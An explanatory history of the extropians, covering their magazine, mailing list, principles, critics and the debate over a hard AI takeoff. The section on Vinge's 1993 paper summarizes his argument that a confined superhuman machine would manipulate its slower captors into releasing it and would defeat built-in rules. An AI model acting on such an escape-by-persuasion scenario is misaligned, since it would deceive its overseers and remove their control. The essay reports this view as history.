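# The extropians and the origins of AI risk concern and techno-accelerationism

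## Who were the extropians?

The extropians were a small group of technological optimists, mostly Californian and mostly libertarian, who believed people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing and death. They started a magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988, argued on an email list from 1991, and held five conferences between 1994 and 2001. The Extropy Institute, the non-profit at the centre of the movement, closed in 2006.

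The extropians matter to the history of artificial intelligence because of the people who wrote to that list. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who later did much to spread the idea that advanced AI could destroy humanity, both took part when they were young. Other members continued to believe that technology should advance as fast as possible. Writers today trace both the warnings about AI and the calls to speed it up back to the extropians. Some of these links are supported by good evidence, but others rest on little more than similar ideas.

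The group's name comes from "extropy", a word meant as the opposite of entropy, the physicists' measure of disorder. In Extropy Institute's *Next Steps*, the letter announcing the institute's closure, its last president, Natasha Vita-More, credited the co-founder Tom Bell with coining the word in 1988. But the novelist Diane Duane had already used it in a 1983 Star Trek book, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*. For the extropians it stood for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. Nobody could measure extropy, and in Extropy Institute's *Principles of Extropy* the group's main philosopher, Max More, called it "only" a metaphor for whatever helps people flourish.

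### A magazine with fifty copies

More grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor and studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford in the 1980s. As a student he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American firm that freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them, according to *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story in the British newspaper the *Observer* (McClellan, 1995). He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate at the University of Southern California and met Bell, another graduate student, who wrote as T. O. Morrow. O'Connor changed his name to More to remind himself "always to improve, never to be static", according to an earlier magazine profile quoted in *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2002).

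The two men printed 50 copies of the first *Extropy* in August or September 1988, according to *The Extropian Creed* by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000). For the early issues, the table of contents in Reboil's *Extropy*, a wiki page on the magazine, lists a running series on neural networks, essays by Bell on love as a contract and on monogamy, and one by O'Connor titled "What's Wrong With Death?". The byline "Max More" first appears in issue 6. The magazine's subtitle was originally "Vaccine for Future Shock" and later "Journal of Transhumanist Thought". More moved the magazine to the web after 17 printed issues, the last in 1996.

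The extropian movement began in print in the 1980s and went online in the 1990s. *A double feature on the extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls them an online group active in the 1990s, and many people know them only that way. But issue 6 carried an essay that Hughes dates to 1990, so More and Bell had published about six issues, with a set of principles and a circle of contributors, before there was any email list.

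### The ideas they started from

The extropians were one variety of transhumanist. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome human biological limits. Max More defined it in 1990 as a class of philosophies that aim at a "posthuman" condition, a life so altered that the word "human" no longer quite fits. The extropians differed from other transhumanists mainly in their politics, which they summed up, along with their optimism, in a short list of Extropian Principles.

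The extropians took most of their technical hopes from other people's books, especially *Engines of Creation* (1986) by the engineer Eric Drexler and *Mind Children* (1988) by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. More included both on his short list of basic books for newcomers, and he reviewed *Mind Children* in the magazine's second issue. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, gives the members' own account of what they drew from the two books.

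The extropians took the idea of nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, from Drexler. David Krieger, who wrote many of the FAQ's answers, expected such machines to lead to far faster computers, robots small enough to repair a living cell, and desktop factories that could make almost anything, including copies of themselves. He cited living cells as proof that molecular machinery can work. He thought the technology might arrive in ten years, but guessed it would take 20 or 25. More than 25 years have passed, and nobody has built a desktop factory of that kind.

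Many of the extropians' other hopes also depended on nanotechnology. Cryonics, the freezing of people after death for later revival, requires a way to repair both the damage from freezing and whatever killed the patient. Krieger conceded that this was far from certain. "Being frozen is the second-worst thing that can happen to you," he wrote, the worst being to die without being frozen. Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer and nanotechnologist, argued that a person who signs up lives if cryonics works and is dead if it fails, while a person who does not sign up is dead either way. This argument leaves out the price of signing up and the odds of success, and the main question is whether a very small chance of revival justifies the price. Robert Munafo, who republished the FAQ, added a note comparing the case for cryonics to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should bet on God because there is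 everything to gain.

The extropians took from Moravec the idea of uploading, the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind from brain to computer. The argument assumes that memory, belief and personality lie in the connections between nerve cells. If so, a computer model of every cell and connection, able to change as a brain does when it learns, should have the same personality as the original. Krieger also described a gradual version, in which tiny computers replace the neurons one at a time, so that the person never loses consciousness and no duplicate is made. Uploading would also depend on nanotechnology, which would supply both the instruments to examine the brain and the computers to run the copy. Krieger expected uploaded minds to think hundreds or thousands of times faster than people do.

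A mind improved in that way, or a machine that had never been human, might become a superintelligence, an intellect far more capable than any human at nearly everything. Moravec expected robots to take over from people and did not mind. He told the critic Mark Dery in 1993 that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket", in an exchange that Goertzel quoted with some alarm.

The last of the basic ideas is the Singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange for people to foresee. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularized the idea. Dani Eder and Peter McCluskey, who answered the FAQ's questions on it, also defined it as the moment when technological progress is fastest, before physical limits slow it down.

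They also estimated when computers would match the brain's processing power. They reckoned that a brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 1,000 connections that can fire up to 1,000 times a second, which makes 10¹⁷ bits per second. A personal computer in 1998 could process about 2 × 10¹⁰ bits per second, and the cost of hiring one engineer would buy a hundred of them, for a total of 2 × 10¹². The brain's figure was 50,000 times higher. If performance for a given price doubled every two years, closing the gap would take 16 doublings, or 32 years, giving a date around 2030. They wrote that the most common guess among extropians was about 2035. The calculation covers only hardware, not whether anyone would know how to turn that much computing power into a mind.

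Not every extropian expected a Singularity. More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, attributed the expectation only to "some of us".

### The institute, the list and the conferences

Sources disagree about when More and Bell founded the Extropy Institute, but 1992 is the better date. More gave it in a notice to the list, *Extropy Institute* (1997), where he described the institute as an outgrowth of the magazine, and Hughes gives the same date. Vita-More's closing letter, the Lifeboat Foundation's account and *The Subculture*, a chapter of a book on the origins of Bitcoin, all give 1990.

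The magazine confirms the 1992 date, since More announced the institute's launch in issue 9. In the 1998 thread *Wanted: Extropia Article*, a reader cited issue 8 as Winter 1991–92, and the Internet Archive dates its copy of *Extropy* issue 10 to 1993, so issue 9 came out in 1992. *The Subculture* is not very reliable in any case. It counts the physicist Richard Feynman among the magazine's subscribers, but he died in February 1988, months before the first issue.

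The email list is therefore about a year older than the institute that later ran it. Perry Metzger, a computer security specialist, set it up in 1991. More confirmed this in a 2001 message to the list, *Diminishing degrees of separation*, and added that Metzger had been "an incredibly prolific poster" before he stopped posting entirely.

The conferences, called Extro, brought the list's members together with better-known guests. The programmes survive in Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits*.

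| Conference | Date and place | Keynote speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Extro 1 | 30 April–1 May 1994, Sunnyvale | Hans Moravec |
| Extro 2 | 17–18 June 1995, Santa Monica | Marvin Minsky, AI pioneer at MIT |
| Extro 3 | 9–10 August 1997, San Jose | Eric Drexler |
| Extro 4 | 7–8 August 1999, Berkeley | Max More |
| Extro 5 | 15–17 June 2001, San Jose | Ray Kurzweil, inventor and futurist |

The institute's page mistakenly gives 20 April as the start of Extro 1. On 29 April, Russell Whitaker was still inviting people to a party on the eve of the conference (*Pre-Extro I conference party*, 1994).

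More than one of the Extro conferences covered machine intelligence. At Extro 3, Minsky, Merkle, the economist Robin Hanson and two others discussed whether AI would arrive gradually or as a Singularity. At Extro 5, Yudkowsky sat on a panel called "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence". Extro 4 dealt mostly with ageing and genetic engineering.

The institute never held a sixth conference. It ran an online meeting in 2004 to answer conservative critics of biotechnology, and in 2006 its board voted unanimously to close it. Vita-More wrote that the institute considered its mission "essentially completed" and that its members should now promote More's proactionary principle, a rule for protecting the freedom to innovate. Discussion had already moved to a successor mailing list, extropy-chat, where some of the original members still post.

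### How many there were, and what survives

Magazine readers, institute members and mailing list subscribers were different groups, and the figures for them differ widely. Goertzel put the magazine's subscribers at several thousand before it moved to the web. McClellan reported about 360 paid-up institute members in March 1995, with another 500 people following the list. Hughes wrote that the main list and its regional offshoots had attracted thousands of subscribers over a decade, which is consistent with McClellan's lower figure if people joined and left during that time. The conferences were small, and More counted 165 people at Extro 3.

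The institute was short of money throughout. More later recalled, in a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, that two graduate students "with no money" had started it. He admitted to McClellan in 1995 that it was just scraping by, and its headquarters was an upstairs room in his apartment in Marina del Rey. In March 1997 the basic American membership cost $30, according to More's notice *Extropy Institute information* (1997). By November he was asking $95, though students still paid $30.

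Hughes cites polls of list participants from early 2002 in which more than 80 per cent of respondents were male and more than half were under 30. Participants chose whether to answer, so the percentages are rough. He also wrote that some women had left the list because of its aggressive style of argument. Hughes was arguing for a more left-wing transhumanism and had reason to emphasize these points, but the other accounts don't contradict him.

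The archive of the original list holds about 130,000 messages, written by some 2,000 authors over about eight years, or roughly 45 messages a day. Including extropy-chat, the total is about 256,000 messages over some 20 years.

The public archive is missing the list's first five years, however. It begins on 25 July 1996, when More told subscribers that the list had moved to a new server and that their posts were now appearing on an archive. The sources for the earlier years are the magazine, some press reports and a few messages that readers forwarded elsewhere. One of these messages, Wilson (1994), *Extropians List Statistics*, counts 24 messages by 21 people for a week around the end of May 1994. Wilson forwarded it as a joke about how quiet the list had become, so it is no guide to a normal week.

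Because of the gap, members who did most of their writing before mid-1996, as Metzger may have done, are much less well documented than those who arrived later, such as Yudkowsky. Claims that extropians were the first to discuss some idea in, say, 1993 are often impossible to check. Even members found the early years obscure. In *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the list where he could read about the institute's founding, its first funders and its charter.

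Part of the magazine was also nearly lost. *Rescuing the Extropy Magazine archives* (Deku-shrub, 2017) announced that most of the back issues had been recovered, and a reader replied that he had scanned seven more, leaving only the second issue missing.

### A Sunday in Culver City

The press began covering the extropians in the mid-1990s. Ed Regis attended Extro 1 and wrote about them for *Wired* in October 1994. Hughes thinks the article greatly increased their visibility. A few months later, McClellan described an ordinary meeting held one Sunday in a member's apartment in Culver City, Los Angeles.

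The meeting was about the institute's finances. Those present talked about a book, courses in future studies, and a cable news programme that would report newly discovered genes and faster chips instead of disasters. A man who called himself Jay Prime Positive said he would like several bodies after uploading, at least one of them female. Regina Pancake, who built props for science fiction films, had come to the group through cryonics, which she took up after a car crash. McClellan noted that many members had also come through cryonics. At the end Jay demonstrated the extropian handshake, which was supposed to finish with a leap towards the stars, though the ceiling was too low for it.

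McClellan was writing to amuse, and the article's headline text calls the group a cult. But he also found More calm and hard to argue with, and said that scientists in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same ideas. *The Subculture* supports his picture of a sociable local scene, mentioning a shared house called Nextropia and parties where people dressed as space colonists.

That side of the movement faded as the list grew. Hughes wrote that by 2002 most people who considered themselves extropians had never met another. When someone on the list asked about the handshake, Amara Graps replied in *Extropians "handshake"* (2001) that she had seen More do it a couple of times but no longer remembered how it went.

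### Members and guests

Ten people recur in the history of the group's ideas about AI and progress:

- Max More, philosopher, co-founded the magazine and the institute and wrote the Extropian Principles.
- Natasha Vita-More, an artist formerly known as Nancie Clark, married More in 1996 and was the institute's president when it closed.
- Robin Hanson, an economist, wrote for the magazine from issue 8 onwards, first on betting markets as a way to settle factual disputes and later on the economics of uploading.
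- Anders Sandberg founded the Swedish transhumanist group Aleph and spoke at the last three Extro conferences.
- Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, organised the World Transhumanist Association in the late 1990s as a broader and less libertarian home for the same interests.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the younger members, argued on the list for building a machine smarter than people and letting it solve the other problems.
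- Hal Finney, a programmer, explained electronic cash to the magazine's readers in issue 10 and was later one of the first users of Bitcoin.
- Eugen Leitl, a chemist who posted from Germany, was a regular in the list's technical arguments.
- Perry Metzger started the list. Giulio Prisco, writing for CryptoCoinsNews, called him a "staunch, uncompromising Extropian Libertarian".
- Prisco himself, an Italian writer with a background in physics, matters chiefly as a later chronicler and defender of the movement.

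Lists of famous extropians usually include several other people, whose ties to the movement varied considerably. The Effective Altruism Forum post lists Minsky and Drexler as prominent members, and Goertzel put Minsky, Moravec, Drexler, Kurzweil and the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly among the names "behind the movement". Moravec published two articles in the magazine, and Hughes describes him as a member of the institute's board. Drexler contributed to two of the magazine's group discussions. Minsky and Kurzweil appear in the conference programmes as invited speakers, which is evidence that the extropians admired them and that they were willing to come. It does not show that they took part in the daily argument on the mailing list, where Yudkowsky, Hanson, Finney and the others developed their views.

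## What did the extropians believe?

Max More set out the group's beliefs in the Extropian Principles, a short statement that he rewrote several times between 1990 and 2003. Version 2.6, from January 1996, lists five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Members remembered them by the phrase "Best do it so!", which is formed from their initials, according to the FAQ by Hibbert and colleagues. When More posted this version to the list in July 1996 for newer subscribers, he told them that extropians shared these attitudes "to various degrees".

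### Growth without limits

Boundless expansion meant treating no limit as permanent. More asked extropians to seek greater intelligence, wisdom and effectiveness, an unlimited lifespan and a future in space. In an earlier version, *The Extropian Principles V. 2.01*, More (1992) used the blunter term "personal power" instead of "effectiveness".

He also rejected resource scarcity as a reason to slow down. He argued that market prices lead people to conserve, find substitutes and invent, and that space holds far more energy and material than Earth. He attacked an "apocalyptic environmentalism" that "hallucinates catastrophe".

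Self-transformation required believers to keep criticizing their own opinions and to improve their minds and bodies with whatever worked. More's list of methods included drugs, meditation and fuzzy logic, and he expected direct links between brains and computers soon. He acknowledged that such experiments are risky, but wanted each person to weigh the risks and accept the results. Extropians would "vigorously resist" anyone who used the state to impose a view of what was safe.

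### Dynamic optimism

More traced dynamic optimism to his student years in mid-1980s Oxford, which seemed to him full of people who protested for the sake of protesting. He also distrusted the assumption that everything will turn out well without effort. In an essay first published in issue 8 of *Extropy* and revised in 1997, he proposed an "active, empowering, constructive attitude" in place of both.

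He distinguished this attitude from a forecast. The belief that life will get better is a factual claim, but optimism in his sense also included "personal commitments to certain modes of thinking and behaving", whatever the odds. Of the twelve traits he listed, five concern how people interpret experience, such as questioning supposed limits and not complaining. The other seven concern action, such as judging situations objectively, trying fresh approaches and taking responsibility for the outcome. An optimist should notice warning signs, he wrote, but attend to the downsides only as much as it helps them move ahead.

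More supported the essay with research by the psychologist Martin Seligman. In one study, the insurer Met Life hired 1,000 salespeople, half of whom scored as optimists on Seligman's questionnaire and half as pessimists. The optimists sold 8 per cent more than the pessimists in the first year and 31 per cent more in the second. Met Life also hired 129 people who had failed its usual test but scored high on optimism. They outsold the pessimists in the first group by 21 per cent in the first year and 57 per cent in the second.

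Results like these support optimism as a policy for people whose success depends on persistence. But a failed sales call does little harm, and the next one may succeed. The study doesn't apply to a technology where there might be no chance to try again after the first serious mistake. More's optimism was also partly a forecast. He wrote in the same essay that realistic people must normally be optimistic, and in the Principles he projected "continuing progress".

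Members used More's essay to encourage each other. In September 1997 Holly Pearson told the list that she was falling behind as everything accelerated, and would be lucky to be alive in five years. Dan Fabulich replied by posting the essay, which he said was what made extropy great for him. Ira Brodsky had found the idea sensible but familiar, writing in 1996 that "It is Dale Carnegie," the self-help author.

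Yudkowsky objected much more strongly in January 1999. "The future isn't a playground, it's a minefield," he wrote, arguing that armies always find uses for new technologies and that progress makes it cheaper to kill people. In *Dynamic optimism*, More (1999) answered that the principle had never implied a future without dangers. Yudkowsky then quoted the sentence he disliked, which said that extropians acknowledge problems but do not let them "dominate our thinking and our direction". He thought problems should dominate, beginning with survival, and wrote that "someone has to keep track of the threats". Curt Adams replied that More had ruled out defeatism, not fear or worry.

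More and Adams were right about the text, but Yudkowsky had found a real disagreement. Yudkowsky wanted threats to come first, while More wanted people to limit the attention they gave them.

### How much they said about danger

More came closest to a warning when discussing "intelligent technology", the principle that people should use science to overcome the limits of biology and culture. He wrote that extropians favour "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but in the same sentence he refused to "stifle evolutionary advancement", and soon afterwards he recommended "surging ahead". He did not explain which technologies needed care or what that care would involve. He mentioned artificial intelligence only in a list of things that would speed up the transformation. Because he expected people to merge with their machines eventually, he had no reason to ask what the machines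 might do to them.

More (1998) was somewhat more guarded in *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*. He wrote that extropians do not pursue technology for its own sake and that they steer "between complacence and recklessness". He also warned that changes to complex systems have unintended consequences, but he meant social reform. He used "danger" or "dangerous" three times in the statement, each time about people controlling others or suppressing their ideas.

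The magazine's contents give a similar impression. Reboil lists more than 150 titles from issues 2 to 17, and only two plainly concern dangerous technology, both in issue 12: a forum called "Nanarchy", on automated police and defence systems, and Robin Hanson's "Wormhole Warfare". The economist Julian Simon, who thought fears about population and resources were mistaken, got two articles and a set of reviews of his books. Titles are an imperfect guide, since an article on uploading may well have discussed what could go wrong.

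Members sometimes discussed catastrophes on the email list. Hughes wrote that they generally "waved off" such risks as easy to fix or worth taking for the rewards. Yudkowsky's minefield message is evidence that not everyone dismissed them.

### Spontaneous order

Spontaneous order was the most political of the five principles. The idea came from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who used the term for order that arises from many independent choices without a central planner. In *Order Without Orderers* (1991), an essay in issue 7, More explained how extropians should use the idea.

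He conceded that transhumanists needed some constraint, since they wanted powerful technologies that would change society enormously. As a constraint, he proposed leaving society as a whole unplanned. He argued that a planner cannot direct an economy because much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that the producers who have it cannot put it into words. Even if a planner collected it all, it would be out of date. Prices solve this problem by giving people the information they need without anyone having to understand the whole system.

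More found the same pattern in evolution, language and the brain. He also described software in which programs would bid against one another for memory and disk space, and he expected the same market principles to help coordinate the parts of an artificial intelligence. He extended the argument to the future of the species, saying that governments that could not plan industry would do no better at planning "our transhuman development". He wanted to abolish the US Food and Drug Administration and the laws on genetic self-modification, and to keep only the rule that nobody may interfere with another person's path of development.

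The argument works best against planners who need knowledge scattered among millions of people. It is weaker against a rule that forbids one known hazard, because a regulator can ban a poison without understanding the whole economy. Max More relied on property rights, with restitution to the victims, to deal with harm to others. But a large enough disaster might leave no victims alive to compensate and no offender able to pay.

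### From spontaneous order to the open society

The principle of spontaneous order was a late addition. When Hal Finney joined the list in August 1991, the Principles had "Cooperative Diversity" in its place, as he reminded More five years later. By 1996 More wanted to remove it. He told the list that he had considered this for well over a year, because most people could not grasp the idea and it might suggest that extropians liked every spontaneous order. Even Hanson had "trouble grasping its centrality".

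James Daugherty pointed out that violence and coercion also seem to arise spontaneously. He suggested replacing spontaneous order with self-ownership, the basis of Murray Rothbard's argument for a society without a state. Max More agreed at once and planned a principle called self-ownership that would include free markets. So in 1996 More was looking for a clearer way to state the same politics.

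Two years later, in October 1998, More changed the politics too. He wrote that he still thought markets were usually the best way to organize things, but no longer wanted to make them essential. He said an economy without money would be "perfectly compatible" with the Principles if anyone could make it work, but a "Stalinist transhumanism" would not. Ten days later he announced that Open Society had replaced Spontaneous Order.

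| Version 2.6 (1996) | Version 3.0 (1998) | Version 3.11 (2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Boundless Expansion | Perpetual Progress | Perpetual Progress |
| Self-Transformation | Self-Transformation | Self-Transformation |
| Dynamic Optimism | Practical Optimism | Practical Optimism |
| Intelligent Technology | Intelligent Technology | Intelligent Technology |
| Spontaneous Order | Open Society | Open Society — Information and Democracy |
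| – | Self-Direction | Self-Direction |
| – | Rational Thinking | Rational Thinking |

More's treatment of democracy is the clearest sign of the change. In 1996 he grouped it with tribalism, feudalism and authoritarianism as something people were evolving away from. In 1998 he favoured the rule of law and accepted many kinds of open society, and by 2003 he had put "Democracy" in a heading. In that version, which the Lifeboat Foundation reprints, he also qualified the call for unlimited growth by saying that growth should go "in healthy directions".

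In 1996 More called on extropians to resist people who used "the institutionalized coercion of the State" to impose their judgments of safety. In 1998 he removed the mention of the State from that sentence but still called for resistance to coercion.

Hughes attributed the new version to outside critics, less libertarian transhumanists and probably More's own maturing. He dated it to 2000, but the copyright line and More's messages date it to 1998. Hughes also counts Bostrom's World Transhumanist Association among the influences. More already had doubts about spontaneous order by 1995, and Bostrom organized the association in 1997, so it cannot have started the change. It may have influenced the new version, since More thanked Bostrom for commenting on drafts.

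The members' views seem to have changed less than the text. According to Hughes, 56 per cent of list participants polled in early 2002 called themselves libertarians or anarchists. Another 15 per cent chose other positions, most of which he described as favouring a minimal state.

### The reading list

More attached a list of books to the Principles, and the FAQ's authors recommended the same first ten. Besides Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and Moravec's *Mind Children*, they were:

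- Richard Dawkins, *The Selfish Gene*, on evolution from the point of view of genes, with a chapter on ideas that spread in a similar way.
- Paul Churchland, *Matter and Consciousness*, an introduction to the philosophy of mind by a philosopher who holds that the mind is the brain.
- David Friedman, *The Machinery of Freedom*, which argues for private law and protection in place of the state.
- Julian Simon, *The Ultimate Resource*, on human ingenuity as the answer to scarcity.
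- Ed Regis, *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a journalist's account of scientists with extreme ambitions.
- Robert Anton Wilson, *Prometheus Rising*, on changing one's own habits of mind.
- Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* and Marc Stiegler's *The Gentle Seduction*, the two works of fiction.

The longer list included Stephen Covey's *The 7 Habits of Highly Effective People* and Drexler's technical *Nanosystems*. In 1998 More dropped Jan Narveson's *The Libertarian Idea* and added Hayek's *The Constitution of Liberty* and Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. Hughes thought the economics titles still pointed towards a market society without a state. Friedman did favour such a society, but neither Hayek nor Popper wanted to abolish government.

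### The critics

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for early work on virtual reality, thought the extropians' basic mistake was to treat everything that exists as information. He called this "information positivism" in *Getting Deeper into the Topspin*, an online companion to his editorial in the magazine *SPIN*. On this view, a mind is information, so a person can escape death by keeping a backup. But an economy is information too, and people who think this way may come to see it as "equally deserving" with a person, or more so, since it has people as its parts. Lanier replied that information exists only for someone with the culture to read it, and wrote that a Macintosh is the same as a toaster to a Martian.

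Lanier used the word "extropian" loosely, applying it to *Wired* magazine and the politician Newt Gingrich. His complaint does not fit More's account of the market. More called the market purposeless and valued it because it lets people pursue their own purposes. The complaint fits Moravec better. In the 1993 exchange with Mark Dery, Moravec also said that unhappy lives and horrible deaths had always been part of history, and that what matters in the long run is "what's left over".

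That remark troubled Goertzel as well. He shared the extropians' impatience with governments that restrict experiments on one's own mind and body. But he thought their mixture of technology and libertarian politics lacked compassion, and that they paid little attention to how the benefits would reach the poor. His friend Sasha Chislenko, a contributor to *Extropy*, once told him, only half joking, that companies should meter air and let people who could not pay suffocate. Goertzel later learned that this was a variation on More's argument that air is polluted because nobody owns it. More, however, was only discussing how to stop pollution. Goertzel added that Chislenko was always generous in person.

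In the mid-1990s Goertzel asked the list whether compassion might be a universal value. He got some insults and some replies in the manner of Ayn Rand, and then the members returned to their other topics. More gave a better answer in version 3.0, where he called benevolence a virtue, by which he meant a disposition to be helpful rather than a duty to sacrifice one's interests. Krieger's answer in the FAQ was harsher. He argued that progress requires selection and that enforced equality of outcome leads to stagnation. Neither man offered anything definite to people who lose out. But Goertzel overstated his case when he wrote that extropian doctrine ruled out socialist members, because More had put no such rule in version 3.0.

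Hughes objected mainly that the extropians had no plan for society as a whole. They expected the Singularity to arrive without collective effort and thought the best insurance for each of them was to stay at the leading edge of technology. He wanted transhumanists to use government to make new technologies safe and fairly shared. He preferred the World Transhumanist Association's declaration, which warned that intelligent life could go extinct through a disaster or war involving advanced technologies. More included no comparable warning in the 1996 or 1998 Principles.

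### Growth and control

Throughout these revisions, More held that intelligence should grow without limit and that nobody should control its growth. These views are compatible if people improve their own minds at their own risk and none of them gets far ahead of the rest, but they conflict if a machine with its own aims becomes far more intelligent than anyone. Such a machine could interfere with everyone's development, which More's one remaining rule forbids, but preventing this in advance would require someone to control how intelligence grows. More, Vita-More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky were still debating the future of AI decades later, at an online meeting described in Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026).

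## Why did some extropians expect a sudden takeoff, and who disagreed?

Extropians who believed that machines would one day outthink people disagreed about how quickly it would happen. They came to call the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the "takeoff". A hard takeoff takes hours to months, and a soft one takes years or decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff because machines would design better machines, and each generation would work faster than the last. Robin Hanson and Max More thought progress depended on too many other things to be that fast. The disagreement matters because a hard takeoff would leave people little time to correct mistakes.

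### Vinge's warning

Much of the argument was about *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a paper Vinge gave at a NASA symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993) predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. "Shortly after, the human era will be ended," he wrote. He added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge expected rapid change because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt mainly through natural selection, which can only test designs in the real world. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A superhuman intelligence would run such tests faster still and could use them to design its own successors.

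Vinge took the idea of a runaway from the statistician I. J. Good, who predicted an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge didn't expect the machine to be docile, and thought it would be no more a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge also doubted that anyone could prevent or contain the Singularity. He argued that automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country which banned it would only ensure that someone else got there first. Eric Drexler had suggested confining superhuman machines and examining their results safely, but Vinge thought they would escape. He compared such a machine to a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of the prisoner's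 own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that led to release. Vinge thought building rules into the machine would also fail, because rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than unrestricted competitors.

Vinge thought human extinction was possible, and perhaps not the most frightening outcome. He still hoped people could influence how the process began. He thought combining people with computers would probably be an easier route to superhuman intelligence than building AI from scratch, and he suggested research projects to encourage it.

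Vinge wondered what the world would be like a month or two after the Singularity, "or a day or two", but he did not calculate how fast the changes would happen and admitted that he had only analogies to reason from.

### The four-year calculation

Yudkowsky gave a calculation in his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity". The philosopher David Chalmers later quoted it, and in *The Singularity* (2010) he called it a "speed explosion" to distinguish it from Good's intelligence explosion.

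The calculation starts from the observation that computing speed doubles about every two years. Yudkowsky assumed that each doubling takes two years of researchers' work. If the researchers are AIs running on the computers they design, they think twice as fast after a doubling. They still need two years of their own time for the next doubling, but only one year passes for everyone else.

| Doubling | Researchers' speed, compared with humans | Calendar time needed | Total time elapsed |
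|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 2 | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3rd | 4 | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| 4th | 8 | 3 months | 3.75 years |
| 10th | 512 | 1.4 days | 3.996 years |
| 20th | 524,288 | 2 minutes | just under 4 years |

The doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, a total that approaches 4. After *n* doublings, 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed, so on these assumptions the number of doublings becomes infinite after four years.

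Yudkowsky's own figures are consistent with this. In a version that Hanson quoted on the list in 1998, Yudkowsky wrote that the first three doublings would take two years, then one year, then six months, and that computing power would go to infinity six months later. The total is again four years. His predicted dates varied more. According to Chalmers, the 1996 essay predicted a Singularity by 2021, while the 1998 version put human-level computers at around 2035 if hardware kept improving at its usual rate.

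Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, had published a more careful version a decade earlier. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that it would fall faster in proportion to the number of computer scientists, human or artificial. He wrote *c* for the size of that community, counting the human one as 1, *x* for the computing power a dollar buys, and *R* for the rate of spending on AI computers:

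- dc/dt = R·x
- d(ln x)/dt = A·c, where A = (ln 2)/4

Together these give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because growth depends on the square of *c*, the community becomes infinitely large after a finite time for any positive rate of spending. If the yearly budget could buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price, this takes under five years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth of it, more than 21.

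Solomonoff warned that an equation that reaches infinity has usually stopped being valid before that point. He concluded only that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

### What the result depends on

Yudkowsky posted a short version of his calculation to the Extropians list in November 1996. Hanson replied on 17 November that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown that it would double every two subjective years. The next day Eugen Leitl rejected even the starting figure. He pointed out that the speed at which computers could fetch data from memory was hardly rising, and he expected progress to come in jumps.

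Hanson's point about smartness concerns software, since faster chips do not guarantee that anyone will write a program that can do a researcher's job. Chalmers also thought software was the main bottleneck in AI, so he considered hardware trends a poor basis for predicting dates.

His other objection is to Yudkowsky's assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each one instead takes one and a half times as much thought as the one before, the calendar times are 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, which sum to eight years instead of four. If each doubling takes twice as much thought as the last, the researchers' extra speed only cancels out the extra difficulty, so every doubling still takes two years and there is no explosion.

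The calculation also assumes that every part of the work speeds up. Suppose that three months of each two-year cycle go to building factories and testing chips, and that faster thinking cannot shorten this time. Ten doublings then take about six years, and every later doubling takes at least three months. Progress would still be very fast, but computing power would never become infinite.

Physical limits rule out infinite intelligence, but Chalmers noted that these limits may be far above human ability, so machines could greatly surpass people before reaching them. The serious question is how much machine intelligence would grow before something slowed it down.

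In 1998 Yudkowsky told the list that he had meant the four-year calculation as an illustration of positive feedback, and that it did not describe a plausible situation. He thought it left out the most important possibility, that machines would become more intelligent as well as faster. In a 2001 message, he complained that people had confused the shrinking doublings with Vinge's idea, which was about greater-than-human intelligence. On his website he later called everything he had written up to 2002 "completely obsolete". His later case for a hard takeoff therefore does not depend on the calculation.

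### The discussion of 1998

Hanson thought conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly, so he organized a discussion of Vinge's version. As he explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson 1998), he invited 34 people, himself included. Thirteen wrote comments, and Vinge replied to them. They debated with anyone who wanted to join in on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September. Good, Drexler, Moravec and Marvin Minsky were among the invitees who did not comment.

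In his own comment, Hanson disputed Vinge's claims that smarter minds would produce still smarter ones ever faster, and that people could not understand the resulting minds. He gave more space to the second claim. He argued that goldfish cannot understand people because goldfish cannot think abstractly at all, but people can, so they could understand a good deal about minds more capable than their own.

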